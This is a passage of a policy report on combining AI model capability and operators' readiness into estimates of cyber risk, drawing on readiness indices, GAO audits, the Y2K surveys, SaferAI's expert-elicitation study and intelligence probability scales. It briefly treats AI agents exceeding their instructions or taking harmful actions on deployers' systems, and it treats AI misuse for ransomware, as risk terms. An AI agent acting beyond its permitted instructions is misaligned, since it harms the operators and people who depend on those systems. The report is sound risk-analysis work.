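Many published "readiness" measures assess whether an organisation can adopt AI and benefit from it, which has little to do with whether it could survive an AI failure. *Why AI Readiness Is an Organizational Learning Problem, Not a Technology Purchase* (2026), for instance, draws on studies of how companies get value from AI and on industry surveys, including one by the network-equipment maker Cisco with 7,985 respondents. Such surveys measure organisations only through what they report about themselves.

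They are also too general for a decision about one system. As *Beyond Model Readiness* (2026) points out, a hospital can be "AI ready" in a broad sense but lack the staff training or data-sharing arrangements that a particular model requires. A hospital that is well prepared for a tool that summarises notes might be badly prepared for an agent that rebooks patients.

Bousetouane (2026), in *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith*, takes the opposite approach with an index for a single AI agent, published in July 2026. The ProofAgent Index scores an agent from 0 to 100 on four dimensions: its behaviour under test (E), the quality of the instructions and tools around it (Q), its compliance with rules (C) and the deployer's governance (G). With equal weights, the overall score is the geometric mean:

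(E × Q × C × G)^(1/4)

One low score lowers a geometric mean more than it lowers an ordinary average. The index also has hard blocks. For example, a critical safety failure caps an agent's score at 64, below the 65 needed for "ready with caveats" and the 85 needed for "ready". Missing evidence also blocks release.

Bousetouane tested the index on twelve set-ups, covering every combination of two industries (health care and finance), three language models of different strength, and either poor or good surrounding instructions and controls. Each set-up was scored on 25 exchanges designed to trap it, then passed or failed on ten new ones. Four passed and eight failed. In a random pairing of a passing set-up with a failing one, the passing set-up has the higher score 98% of the time, counting a tie as half.

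A larger trial of 10,000 exchanges used the same twelve set-ups. The agents made errors in 41.79% of the exchanges, but these were designed to provoke errors, so the figure doesn't predict the error rate in ordinary use. Good instructions and controls cut the overall error rate from 65.74% to 17.84%. They cut the middle model's rate from 49.79% to 0.54%, but even with them the weakest model made errors 52.13% of the time. This is decent evidence that a deployer's choices matter as much as the model. However, the good set-ups improved the instructions, tools, guardrails and governance evidence together, so the trial can't show which of these reduced the errors.

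The scores in Bousetouane's own table also undercut the paper's claim that the behaviour score alone predicts passes and failures much less well than the full index (80% against 98%). Every set-up that passed scored at least 96 on behaviour, and every one that failed scored about 52 or less. On those numbers, behaviour alone separates the two groups perfectly, and the index does slightly worse.

The table also shows that a composite score can hide a serious defect. Two set-ups scored exactly 80, but one passed and the other failed. The one that failed had a weak model, which scored 52 for behaviour, but it scored 92 or 93 on everything else. An ordinary average would have given it about 82, so the geometric mean lowered its score by only about two points.

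The index's main limitation for a joint estimate is that it measures only software and the documents that accompany it. The governance score comes from a profile that the deployer writes and from details such as the agent's version number. A deployer can write that a person oversees the agent, but this doesn't show that the person on the night shift knows how to stop it. The evidence also comes from only twelve set-ups on three Llama models, none of them a frontier model in late 2026, and Bousetouane works for ProofAgent.ai, the company behind the testing software. An inspector could still use the index to help with the first two indicators in the list above, but it would not help with the last two, which require somebody to switch the system off.

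### The American sector assessments

The US government tried to assess AI risk across its infrastructure in 2023 and 2024. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, gave the agencies responsible for each critical infrastructure sector 90 days to report on AI risks to their sectors. Nine agencies produced 17 assessments, covering all 16 sectors and one subsector.

In *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, reviewed these risk assessments. It checked for six activities that it considered the basis of any risk assessment.

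| Activity | Done fully, out of 17 | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the method | 15 | The other two did so in part |
| List the uses of AI | 17 | More than 150 beneficial uses across the sectors |
| Identify the risks | 0 | Only one assessment gave the likelihood of any risk |
| Evaluate the level of risk | 0 | None measured both probability and harm |
| List ways to reduce risk | 16 | One did not |
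| Match those measures to risks | 0 | Seven did so in part, ten not at all |

The agencies had, in effect, listed uses of AI and protective measures that might help if it went wrong. GAO's examples of these measures include backup systems and kill switches. Listing them doesn't show how many operators have installed them.

The agencies blamed the 90-day deadline and how quickly AI was changing. Most also said they lacked data on how their sectors used AI. GAO put much of the blame on the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which had not asked agencies in its template for likelihood, the level of risk or a link between risks and remedies. In August 2024, DHS issued a new template in which it asked agencies to match remedies to uses of AI and to express some risks as percentages or rankings. GAO found that the new template still did not fully cover likelihood or the level of risk.

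DHS agreed to fix the rest by 31 March 2025. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, days before the second round of assessments was due. DHS later paused related work on infrastructure policy because of a federal review. As of February 2026, GAO listed its recommendation as open, with an estimated completion date of 31 March 2027.

A better template would solve only part of the problem, because an agency with no data on its sector could only guess at the likelihood. The agencies needed evidence of readiness before they could do what GAO wanted, and nobody had given them a way to collect it. GAO also withheld which sectors had which gaps, because the assessments might be sensitive. That precaution is reasonable, but it means a hospital or bank can't tell how well its own sector did.

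### The year 2000 precedent

American officials have assessed the country's readiness for a technological risk before, using evidence that companies volunteered. In the late 1990s, many computers stored years as two digits and might have mistaken 2000 for 1900. President Clinton set up the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, led by John Koskinen. The council published four summaries of national readiness during 1999, and much of the material came from surveys by trade associations.

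Companies had been reluctant to discuss their Year 2000 readiness because they might be sued if they wrongly claimed to be ready, or lose customers if they admitted to problems. Ordinary disclosure rules had not helped much. In early 1998, some listed companies left the issue out of their filings on the ground that it was not material to their business. The Office of Management and Budget's *Progress on Year 2000 Conversion* (1998) argued that a disclosure law would remove many of the barriers to sharing information.

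In October 1998, Congress passed a law that limited companies' liability for good-faith statements about readiness. It also let federal agencies run special surveys whose answers were exempt from freedom-of-information requests and could not be used against the companies in civil suits.

Participation was very high in the best-organised sectors. The Department of Energy asked the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), an industry body, to survey the power companies, and 98% of American and Canadian electric systems took part, according to Public Utilities Fortnightly's *News Digest* (1999). NERC already dealt with these companies every day, which must have helped at least as much as the law.

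Elsewhere, information was patchy. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* criticizes the Council's first summary, from January 1999, for mostly describing how working groups were coordinating and giving few figures on readiness. By April the Council could report that most major companies were or would be well prepared, but Koskinen acknowledged that it knew little about smaller ones, according to Government Executive's *Federal Y2K czar offers upbeat assessment* (1999). IndustryWeek's *White House Reports Y2K Improvement, But Still Some Concerns* describes a survey in which 28% of small businesses did not intend to prepare.

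Sectors also reported in different terms, which made them hard to compare. That spring, the telecommunications regulator said it was "guardedly optimistic" and the hospitals' association said most hospitals expected to be ready in time, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Year 2000 Computer Problem*. Officials could not tell from these statements which sector needed help first.

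Officials and industry bodies checked some of the self-reports. NERC and ten regional councils reviewed the power companies' contingency plans, according to a notice from the National Radio Astronomy Observatory. This was useful, but it was one part of the industry checking another. Nuclear power had a regulator, which tracked each plant's safety systems separately from its operating and administrative ones. GAO told Congress that in September 1999 the regulator counted 75 of 103 plants as fully ready and reported that all 103 had fixed any problem that could affect a safe shutdown. A month later, the industry's association said 101 were ready.

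The increase from 75 to 101 may reflect a month of hard work, a more generous count or both. GAO's *Y2K Computing Challenge* (1999) noted a lack of information about whether anyone independent had reviewed the plants' tests, so outsiders could not tell how much of the increase reflected real progress.

After the Council's final report, Clinton predicted "no major national breakdowns", according to CBS News' *Clinton Y2K Concerns*, and he was right. The Senate committee subtitled its closing report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), "Crisis Averted". The absence of major breakdowns supports the Council's overall judgement, but it is much weaker evidence that the underlying surveys were accurate, since a utility that had exaggerated its progress in November 1998 had another year to catch up.

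The precedent carries over to AI only in part. *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States* describes the year 2000 problem as a technical error that companies could test for and correct. Companies could also finish the work, and everyone knew the date that would show whether it had succeeded. An operator preparing for frontier AI has no such date, and next year's models may defeat defences that are adequate today. A survey on AI would therefore have to be repeated for as long as the models keep improving, and companies may tire of answering. But legal protection for honest answers and a trusted industry body to collect them would be as useful now as in 1998.

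### Why the average misleads

In NERC's survey of November 1998, power companies reported that they were, on average, 44% of the way through their Year 2000 repairs and testing. GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* also reported how widely the companies varied. Almost half did not expect to meet the industry's target of June 1999, and about one in six did not expect to be ready until the last three months of that year, which would leave little time to fix unexpected problems. An official who knew only the average could not have told whether the whole industry was running slightly late or a sixth of it was in serious trouble.

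The problem is worse with AI misuse, because attackers can look for the weakest target. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief names hospitals, water and power utilities, community banks and ports among the most exposed, and argues that people who could direct defensive AI are scarce there. If one large bank cuts its patching time from ten days to five, the average for finance improves, but a criminal can break into a community bank as easily as before. A few very slow operators can raise expected harm far more than they raise the average patching time.

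An operator's size is a poor guide to how much its weakness matters. A small rural hospital may be the only one within two hours' drive, and a small software supplier may serve half the clinics in a region. An estimator should count the people who depend on each weak operator and check whether they have an alternative.

Survey results should have a separate category for operators that don't reply. Bousetouane's index treats missing evidence as a reason to block release. That is sensible for a single agent, but applying the same rule to a whole sector would exaggerate the danger, because some operators are just busy. It is safer to give a range. If 60 out of 100 hospitals meet a minimum standard for tested recovery, 15 fail it and 25 don't reply, then between 15% and 40% are not ready. The cheapest way to narrow that range is to visit some of the 25.

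## Combining capability and readiness into one risk figure

The evidence on capability and readiness comes in different units, such as how often a model completes a simulated attack and how many days a hospital takes to install a fix. Analysts in American homeland security usually combine such evidence by treating risk as a function of threat, vulnerability and consequence, the same three factors that FAS uses.

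### The formula

For misuse, the simplest version multiplies three quantities for each group of similar operators and adds up the results:

expected harm per year = sum over all groups of (attempts × chance of success × average loss)

*Attempts* are the number of attacks on that group in a year, and they measure the threat. The *chance of success* measures the vulnerability. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) treats vulnerability as the conditional probability that protections fail if an attack comes. The *average loss* measures the consequence of one successful attack, in dollars, days of outage or lives.

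A model's capability affects the first two terms. A better model lets existing criminals attack more often, lets people who lacked the skill attack too, and makes each attempt more likely to work. Deployers' readiness affects the last two. Fast patching and good alarms lower the chance of success, while paper fallbacks and tested backups reduce the loss.

A joint estimate therefore uses evidence of both capability and readiness to estimate an attack's chance of success, and neither gives that number directly. For example, Mythos Preview's 6 out of 10 on The Last Ones is a success rate against one undefended test network. To estimate the rate for hospitals, the estimator has to adjust for everything the test left out. Data on patching and detection help to determine how large the adjustments should be, but part of the estimate will still be judgement.

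Malfunction needs a different chain, because nobody is attacking:

expected harm per year = agent tasks × chance of a harmful action × chance that nobody stops it in time × average loss

Readiness affects every term here. The deployer decides how many tasks to hand over and with what permissions, and its instructions affect how often the agent goes wrong. In the developer's evidence, how often the model exceeds its instructions matters much more than its skill at hacking.

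### An invented example

Every number in this example is invented. A country has 1,000 operators, of which 10% are well prepared, 60% moderately prepared and 30% poorly prepared. Criminals make 200 attempts a year and spread them evenly. A new model then replaces an old one.

| Group | Attempts | Success rate, old model | Success rate, new model | Outages, old model | Outages, new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
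| Well prepared (100) | 20 | 1% | 3% | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Middling (600) | 120 | 5% | 15% | 6 | 18 |
| Weak (300) | 60 | 20% | 40% | 12 | 24 |
| All (1,000) | 200 | | | 18.2 | 42.6 |

The new model more than doubles the expected number of outages. Weak operators suffer over half of them, although fewer than a third of operators are weak.

But criminals may not spread their attempts evenly. If they aim all 200 at weak operators, they cause 80 outages with the new model. With the old model they would have caused 40, almost as many as random attacks cause with the new one. In this example, how attackers choose their targets matters about as much as which model they have.

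Better readiness can offset much of the risk added by a jump in capability. If the government raises every weak operator to the middling standard, the 42.6 outages fall to 27.6, which removes about three fifths of the increase caused by the new model. The same programme has a larger effect on attackers who look for the weakest target, cutting their outages from 80 to 30, because middling operators are now the easiest targets left.

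If the government upgrades only 100 of the 300 weak operators, the expected number of outages falls from 42.6 to 37.6 when attacks are spread evenly. But attackers who can find the weak operators still cause 80 outages, because the remaining 200 are enough for every attempt.

Cox (2008) made a general criticism of this kind in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, arguing that methods for protecting American infrastructure from terrorists, including one that the Department of Homeland Security used, can misdirect spending. The remedy, in the part of the abstract that SecurityInfoWatch quotes, is a two-level model in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence and then picks the defence that leaves the best outcome. In the example, that means comparing budgets by the outages that remain after the criminals switch targets.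 Real criminals do not know exactly who is weak, so the true figure after the partial upgrade would probably lie between 37.6 and 80.

So far, the example has counted all outages as equal. Suppose instead that an outage lasts one day at a well-prepared operator, three at a middling one and 14 at a weak one. If attacks are spread evenly, they cause about 186 days of outage a year with the old model and 391 with the new. If the weak operators practise recovery and cut their outages to five days, the total with the new model drops to about 175, which is lower than the old model's total even though the operators stop no more attacks than before.

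### Four methods

A *risk matrix* is a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. Officials place each risk in a cell, usually coloured from green to red. The method is quick, fits on a page, and lets people who dislike probabilities take part. But one cell can hold very different risks. If the "possible" band runs from 10% to 50% and the "serious" band from 10 to 100 outages, the expected harm in that cell runs from 1 outage to 50. The jump from 18.2 to 42.6 outages in the example would not change the severity band.

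A *scenario tree* starts from one event and branches at each step. For example, the attacker gets in or fails, the staff notice or don't, and the backups work or don't. The estimator multiplies the probabilities along each path. Trees help find the step where an extra defence would help most, but they grow quickly. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, considered building one for a typical company network but decided against it because no single network could represent its whole class, data on specific set-ups were sparse, and experts might have had to supply an impossible number of estimates.

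A *Bayesian network* is a diagram of linked quantities in which the probability of each depends on those that feed into it. An estimator can enter a model's test score and see how the expected harm changes. This suits AI because one improvement in a model can affect several steps of an attack at once. However, someone has to supply a probability for every link, and the diagram can make guesses look like measurements.

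*Structured expert elicitation* can provide those probabilities where data are missing, so it complements the tree and the network. In its common form, the *Delphi study*, experts make their estimates separately, see one another's reasons and then estimate again. This reduces the influence of the most outspoken expert, but it cannot supply knowledge that none of the experts has.

### SaferAI's nine scenarios

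The study by Murray and colleagues combines a Bayesian network with elicitation. Most of its core team work at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, and they call the study one of the first systematic attempts to put numbers on cyber risk from AI misuse. It has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios by combining a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack. The team settled on nine, from amateur email fraud to espionage by a leading state.
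2. Split each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success. The chance of success is split again into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of what attackers do.
3. Estimate a baseline for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help.
4. Choose test scores that could indicate how much help AI gives. The team used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking-competition puzzles, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws.
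5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve a given task.
6. Draw random values from the experts' ranges, over and over, to get a spread of total annual harm in dollars. This is known as *Monte Carlo simulation*.

An earlier study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), had tried the idea on a single factor.

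The published baseline for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, shows how such numbers are estimated. The team began with an assumed 700 affiliates, the criminals who carry out attacks with ransomware that others supply. It counted about 200 of these as skilled groups of around ten people and assumed that 40% of those groups attack companies of this size. It then assumed that 40% of the remaining 80 groups both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of those break in through software flaws. That left about ten groups, each making an estimated 200 attempts a year.

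For an attack to succeed, the group has to complete a chain of steps. The most likely values include 60% for getting in, 50% for running malicious code and 65% for moving between machines. Every step up to the encryption of the victim's files has a most likely value of at least 50%, but multiplying them all gives only about 6%. This figure is a rough illustration, because Murray and colleagues warn against multiplying most likely values and avoid doing so in their simulation. A model that only raised the chance of getting in from 60% to 90% would increase the total by half. Better patching could lower that chance again.

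The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They covered only the ransomware scenario, because it alone required up to 50 sets of estimates from each person. Each set included a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the true value lay between them. The experts estimated again after an online discussion. For the other eight scenarios, the team had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, make the estimates while playing five kinds of security specialist, and one human expert checked for implausible answers.

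In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI models of autumn 2025 raised expected harm above the baseline. A model able to solve every task in the two test sets raised it considerably further. With the 2025 models, the largest proportional increase was in the scenario of email fraud by amateurs. No single factor drove the increases across all scenarios, so an estimate based only on the chance of success would miss part of the effect.

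Expected harm fell in the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts argued that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, but they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had. Cutting off a long upper tail lowers the average even if nothing else changes, so the fall doesn't establish that AI makes spies less effective.

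The ransomware scenario allows a direct comparison of human and simulated experts. Their probability estimates differed by 6% on average and never by more than 15%. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the simulated experts' estimates were sometimes as much as 70% lower. These gaps compound when the factors are multiplied, so the human experts' estimate of the increase in total harm could be more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues accept that the simulated results may all be too low. Some of the human estimates were also flawed. One expert gave a figure for the effect of AI that was a third of the baseline without AI, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty.

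The main gap for a joint estimate is that each scenario has a target with a fixed standard of security, and the defenders do not react as the attackers improve. Murray and colleagues justify this by saying that attackers will probably adopt AI faster, and they note that the risk models could be extended. An agency with readiness data could replace the single target with several groups, as in the invented example. It would also need new estimates, since the AI models from 2025 are now far behind the frontier. The team advises against using its exact numbers for decisions.

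### Errors in the arithmetic

The National Research Council warned that mistakes in using risk tools range from minor ones to ones that invalidate the results. Several are easy to make when combining capability and readiness into one figure.

Adding a model's capability score to a sector's weakness score can give the same total to very different problems. It is probably the most tempting method, because both are often scored out of ten. A 9 for capability and a 1 for weakness make 10, and so do two 5s, but a brilliant attacker facing an almost impregnable sector is a different problem from an average attacker facing an average one. Multiplying the scores doesn't solve this unless they represent real quantities, since a sector that scores 4 for readiness need not be twice as ready as one that scores 2.

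It's also easy to count a safeguard twice. In the earlier example, the model completes 80% of attack tasks with its safeguards off and 5% with them on. The 5% already includes the safeguards' effect, so multiplying it by a one-in-sixteen chance of getting past them gives about 0.3%, which is far too low. Murray and colleagues similarly left "defence evasion" out of their ransomware chain because an attacker's skill at avoiding detection already affects the chance of completing the other steps.

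Events that look separate may have a common cause. In the invented example, if every attack succeeds or fails independently, the new model will cause between about 32 and 53 outages in most years. But the weak operators might all use the same remote-access software, with a 40% chance in any given year of a flaw that lets every attack on them succeed. In years without the flaw, every attack on them fails. The expected number of outages is still 42.6, but the country now has about 19 outages in six years out of ten and about 79 in the other four. A government with enough repair crews for 55 outages would have enough almost every year if the attacks were independent, but too few in four years out of ten if the operators shared the software.

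The same problem arises within a single attack, because a group skilled enough to break in is also more likely to succeed at the next step. Murray and colleagues therefore asked for the chance of each step given that the previous one had succeeded.

The decimal in 42.6 is also false precision if the success rates are guesses to the nearest five points. In the ransomware baseline, the plausible number of groups ranges from 1 to 40, and the plausible number of attempts per group from 75 to 500 a year. Multiplying the two low values and the two high values gives a range of 75 to 20,000 attempts a year. That range is too wide, since both numbers are unlikely to be extreme in the same direction, but the uncertainty is very large even before the effect of AI is included.

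Rare disasters can account for most of the expected harm. Suppose each of the 42.6 outages costs $1 million, or about $43 million a year in total, and each year also carries a 1% chance of a regional blackout costing $10 billion. The blackout adds $100 million a year to the expected harm, about 70% of the new total, although most decades would pass without one. Murray and colleagues admit that their method handles such events poorly, because experts find it hard to allow for extreme losses when they estimate an average. They suggest modelling the extremes separately, and note that officials may prefer to know the probability that harm exceeds a given amount.

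### The open-weight deadline

While a dangerous capability exists only in closed models, the developer can watch for abuse, ban users and withdraw the model. These measures stop working once an open-weight model of equal ability is released, because users can remove its safeguards and nobody can recall the copies. Until that release, an estimator should multiply the formula's chance of success by the chance of getting past the safeguards, and afterwards drop the extra factor.

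The time between the two releases is therefore the time defenders have to prepare. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that the lag in general capability had averaged four months since January. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated the lag in cyber capabilities at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. A newer analysis, listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page in October, puts the cyber lag at six to seven months.

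| Measurement | Open-weight model | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Several | General capability | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Index of cyber tests | 6 to 7 months |

The October figure was measured too differently to show that the gap is widening again. AISI regards its result on simulated networks as weaker evidence than its result on short tasks, because it used fewer networks. It also thinks its set-up slightly underestimated the open models. The AI newsletter Interconnects makes a related complaint about Epoch's index and the US government's tests, which run models in simple standard software instead of the tools developers train them to use.

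A bigger problem is that a lag can only be measured after an open model has caught up. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched a closed model from February on the short tasks, and CAISI independently found the same. But two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made an unusually large jump in April, and CAISI found GLM-5.2 still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. AISI says its figures do not predict whether open models will replicate that jump. An estimator should treat four months as a cautious planning assumption, since the true deadline may come later.

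Some defensive work fits within four months. The median organisation in the Verizon data took 43 days to fix a known flaw fully. But a 2023 British report cited by Murray and colleagues found that 10% of devices may still lack a fix four months after its release. Prompt patching may also not be enough. According to a report summarised by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The developers had published the fixes in the source code but had not yet sent them to users, so users had no update to install.

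Henry Papadatos of SaferAI says in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* that a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. This comparison, which is a judgement rather than a measurement, is part of his argument against the open release of dangerous capabilities.

In the invented example, suppose criminals get the new model's abilities only when an open-weight model catches up. At 50 upgrades a month, the government needs six months to reach all 300 weak operators. If the open-weight model takes seven months to catch up, the government finishes in time, and attackers who seek out the weakest targets cause 30 outages a year. If it takes four months, 100 weak operators remain, and those attackers can hit each of them twice and still cause about 80 outages a year. At 25 upgrades a month, the government doesn't finish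 in either case, and the three extra months make little difference against such attackers.

This deadline applies only to misuse. The risk of malfunction begins when a deployer gives an agent access to its systems, regardless of what open-weight models can do.

### One number or several

The first argument against a single risk figure is the record of earlier ones. In 2010 the National Research Council judged that breaking risk into threat, vulnerability and consequence was a suitable way to organise information. But it found none of the Department of Homeland Security's methods adequate for decisions, except those for natural disasters, because nobody had tested whether they were valid and reliable. Analysts of natural hazards can draw on historical data and physics-based models, whereas analysts of AI risk have a short record of incidents and must account for AI models that change every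 few months and attackers who adapt.

A total also leaves out details that matter to a decision, such as whether the outages hit the only hospitals in their regions. It can obscure disagreement too, since if one agency expects 10 outages and another expects 100, the average is 55, which neither expects. And a figure that combines misuse with malfunction doesn't show whether to spend money on patching or on limiting what AI agents can do.

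There are still good reasons to use numbers. Murray and colleagues point out that experts who publish specific figures can find exactly where they disagree, which is much harder when they have all agreed on the word "significant". A finance ministry also has to compare risks when it divides a budget, and without numbers it will compare them by instinct. These reasons support putting a number on each factor and each scenario, but they do not require combining those numbers into one overall figure.

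Reporting a range for each scenario preserves most of the information that a single total hides. Suppose the agencies in the invented example are unsure of the new model's success rate against weak operators and put it between 20% and 60%. They would report about 31 to 55 outages a year if attacks were spread evenly, and 40 to 120 if attackers targeted weak operators. The single figure of 42.6 lies inside both ranges, but a minister who saw only that figure would not know that 120 was possible, or that the answer depended so heavily on how attackers choose their targets.

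Ranges are harder to use than a single figure, and a minister can quote whichever end supports their budget plans. The agencies can make such selective quoting more difficult by stating which scenario they consider most likely and what evidence would change their minds.

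## Wording the judgement and scoring it against events

Once the agencies have their ranges, they have to put them into words that every agency will sign and a minister will understand. Intelligence agencies have the most practice at this.

### From question to signed text

A National Intelligence Estimate is the most formal joint judgement that American intelligence agencies write. It goes through roughly five steps:

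1. The officials who want the estimate and the analysts who will write it agree on the question and the period it covers.
2. A small team writes a draft.
3. Representatives of the agencies go through the draft line by line, which they call *coordination*.
4. The drafters put the main conclusions, or *key judgements*, at the front.
5. The heads of the agencies approve the text, and any agency that still disagrees records its dissent.

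The first step matters a great deal for AI because nobody could check an answer to "How dangerous are frontier models?" A question with a checkable answer is "How many hospitals will lose an essential service for more than a day in 2027 because of an attack that used AI?", and its wording also makes clear which evidence the drafters need.

Britain's Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA) sets common standards for the country's analysts. PHIA (2025) tells them to report significant differences that departments can't resolve. It also expects them to keep a fully referenced version of each assessment, including evidence against its judgements. In the United States, Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (ODNI, 2015), also requires analysts to tell readers about significant disagreements. The State Department's intelligence bureau recorded its dissent in the 2002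 estimate on Iraq's weapons.

A dissent is most useful if it gives a number and a reason. For example, a testing agency might estimate a 30% chance of a successful attack when its partners estimate 60%. If the agency's reason is that it expects security staff to stop most intruders, a reader knows that a test with active defenders could settle the disagreement.

Coordination can also hide a disagreement. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* (Mandel and Tetlock, 2018) describes a 1951 American estimate that called a Soviet invasion of Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a founder of American intelligence analysis, asked his colleagues on the board responsible for estimates what probability they took the phrase to mean. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Agencies can guard against this by each writing down a probability before they meet to discuss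 the wording.

### The two scales

Both countries now tie their words to ranges of probability. The British ranges come from PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

| American term | Range | British term | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
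| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely, probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

Agencies from both countries would have to choose one scale before they could sign the same text. An analyst who puts an event at 42% would call it "unlikely" in Washington and a "realistic possibility" in London. The British scale also has no term for an even chance and has other gaps, so an analyst whose estimate is 37% has to round it up or down.

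On this scale, the NCSC's "realistic possibility" that critical systems would become more vulnerable by 2027 meant a chance of 40% to 50%. Haigh's "perhaps likely", about attacks on British company networks, doesn't fit the scale, because adding "perhaps" to "likely" leaves the probability unclear. PHIA warns against wording such as "Y might happen" for the same reason.

### Likelihood and confidence

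A minister who sees only "50%" can't tell whether to pay for more testing, because the figure doesn't show how much new evidence could change it. After a thousand coin tosses, one more would hardly change a 50% estimate of the chance of heads. Analysts may also give an untested model a 50% chance of breaking into a water utility, but only because they know little about it, and one good test could move that estimate to 10% or 90%.

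Analysts therefore report confidence separately, as high, moderate or low. PHIA's ratings take into account the information available, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and volatile the subject is. An estimate of AI risk could rest on good information and rigorous analysis and still warrant only moderate confidence, because the models change so quickly.

ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. Someone who reads "We have moderate confidence that an attack is very likely" may blend the two and conclude that an attack is "fairly likely". Analysts can avoid this by using two sentences: "An attack is very likely. Our confidence in this judgement is moderate, because we have few reports from small operators."

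### Two public texts

PHIA says a judgement should be falsifiable and contain a hypothesis, a probability in words and a timeframe. The Five Eyes cyber security agencies' *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), which six agency heads signed on 22 June, can be tested against that standard, as can the AI section of the *Annual Threat Assessment* that the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) published in March.

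| Question | Five Eyes statement | AI section of the threat assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Which event? | Models exceed industry's expectations and transform cyber attack and defence | AI affects every industry more; it may also aid weapons design and cyber operations |
| By when? | "Months" | "The coming years" |
| How likely? | "Anticipated" | "Will" for the first, "potential" for the rest |
| On what evidence? | None given | A mention of AI's use in recent wars, with no source |

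The best-known line of the Five Eyes statement is "The timeline is not years, it is months." Readers disagreed about what would happen in those months. CyberScoop took the line to mean that advanced hacking capabilities would become widely available to the public within the year. Regan, writing for CNN in *AI could breach government and business defenses in months*, took it to mean that models able to overwhelm government and business defences were months away. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), whose cyber centre signed the statement, used similar words for a third claim. ASD's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026) says that assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date in "months, not years", as the joint statement also says near its end.

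These forecasts could have different outcomes. For example, assumptions could go out of date in three months while the strongest models stayed restricted for a year. The word "months" doesn't set a deadline either, since it could cover eighteen months. A supporter of the statement could cite GPT-6.2 Astra's success on Zero Energy in December as proof, a sceptic could answer that the company was only simulated, and the wording wouldn't settle which of them was right.

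The agencies wrote a call to action for business leaders, and the advice to patch faster and rehearse for incidents is sound on all three readings. The vagueness therefore does less damage than it would in a document for ministers who must choose between hospitals and water utilities. But a public warning can use the official terms, as British Defence Intelligence has done in its regular posts about the war in Ukraine.

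The threat assessment more closely resembles a joint estimate, and its other sections are more precise than its AI section. It judges that foreign hackers and ransomware groups "almost certainly" will continue their attacks, and that in 2026 Beijing "probably" will keep trying to prepare for unification with Taiwan short of conflict. A reader can check both judgements against events. The AI section contains no probability terms. Its only firm date is 2030, by which China aims to lead the world in AI, and the assessment doesn't judge whether China will succeed.

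The agencies' views are also hard to follow from one year to the next. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) notes that the 2024 assessment called governments "likely" to use technologies including generative AI for repression across borders. The 2026 report gives AI more space but has no meaningful mention of its role in disinformation or election interference. Directive 203 asks analysts to explain how their major judgements have changed. Without an explanation, readers can't tell whether the agencies now think these dangers are smaller or just left them out.

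One person's verdict on such texts deserves some caution. The editorial *Judgment and Decision Making Under Uncertainty* summarises a study by Marcoci and colleagues, which found that single raters apply the American standards unreliably and that reliable ratings take a group of at least three. Still, raters can agree more easily on whether a text lacks a date or a probability than on whether its argument is logical.

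### A sentence that events can prove wrong

The line about months could become a judgement such as this one, in which the probability is invented:

> It is likely (70%) that, during 2027, an attack in which an AI model carries out most of the steps without human help will stop an essential service for at least 24 hours at a hospital, bank or water utility in one of the five countries. We have low confidence in this judgement because victims rarely learn what part AI played in an attack.

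The event depends on both the model's capability and the operator's readiness, since the model has to break in and the operator has to fail to recover within a day. The phrase "most of the steps" excludes attacks in which AI played only a minor part, such as polishing one email for a criminal.

The agencies still need to decide who will rule on the outcome, and by when. They might count an attack only if one of the five national cyber agencies has published a finding on it by 31 March 2028. That rule would miss some real attacks, but everyone would know about the bias in advance.

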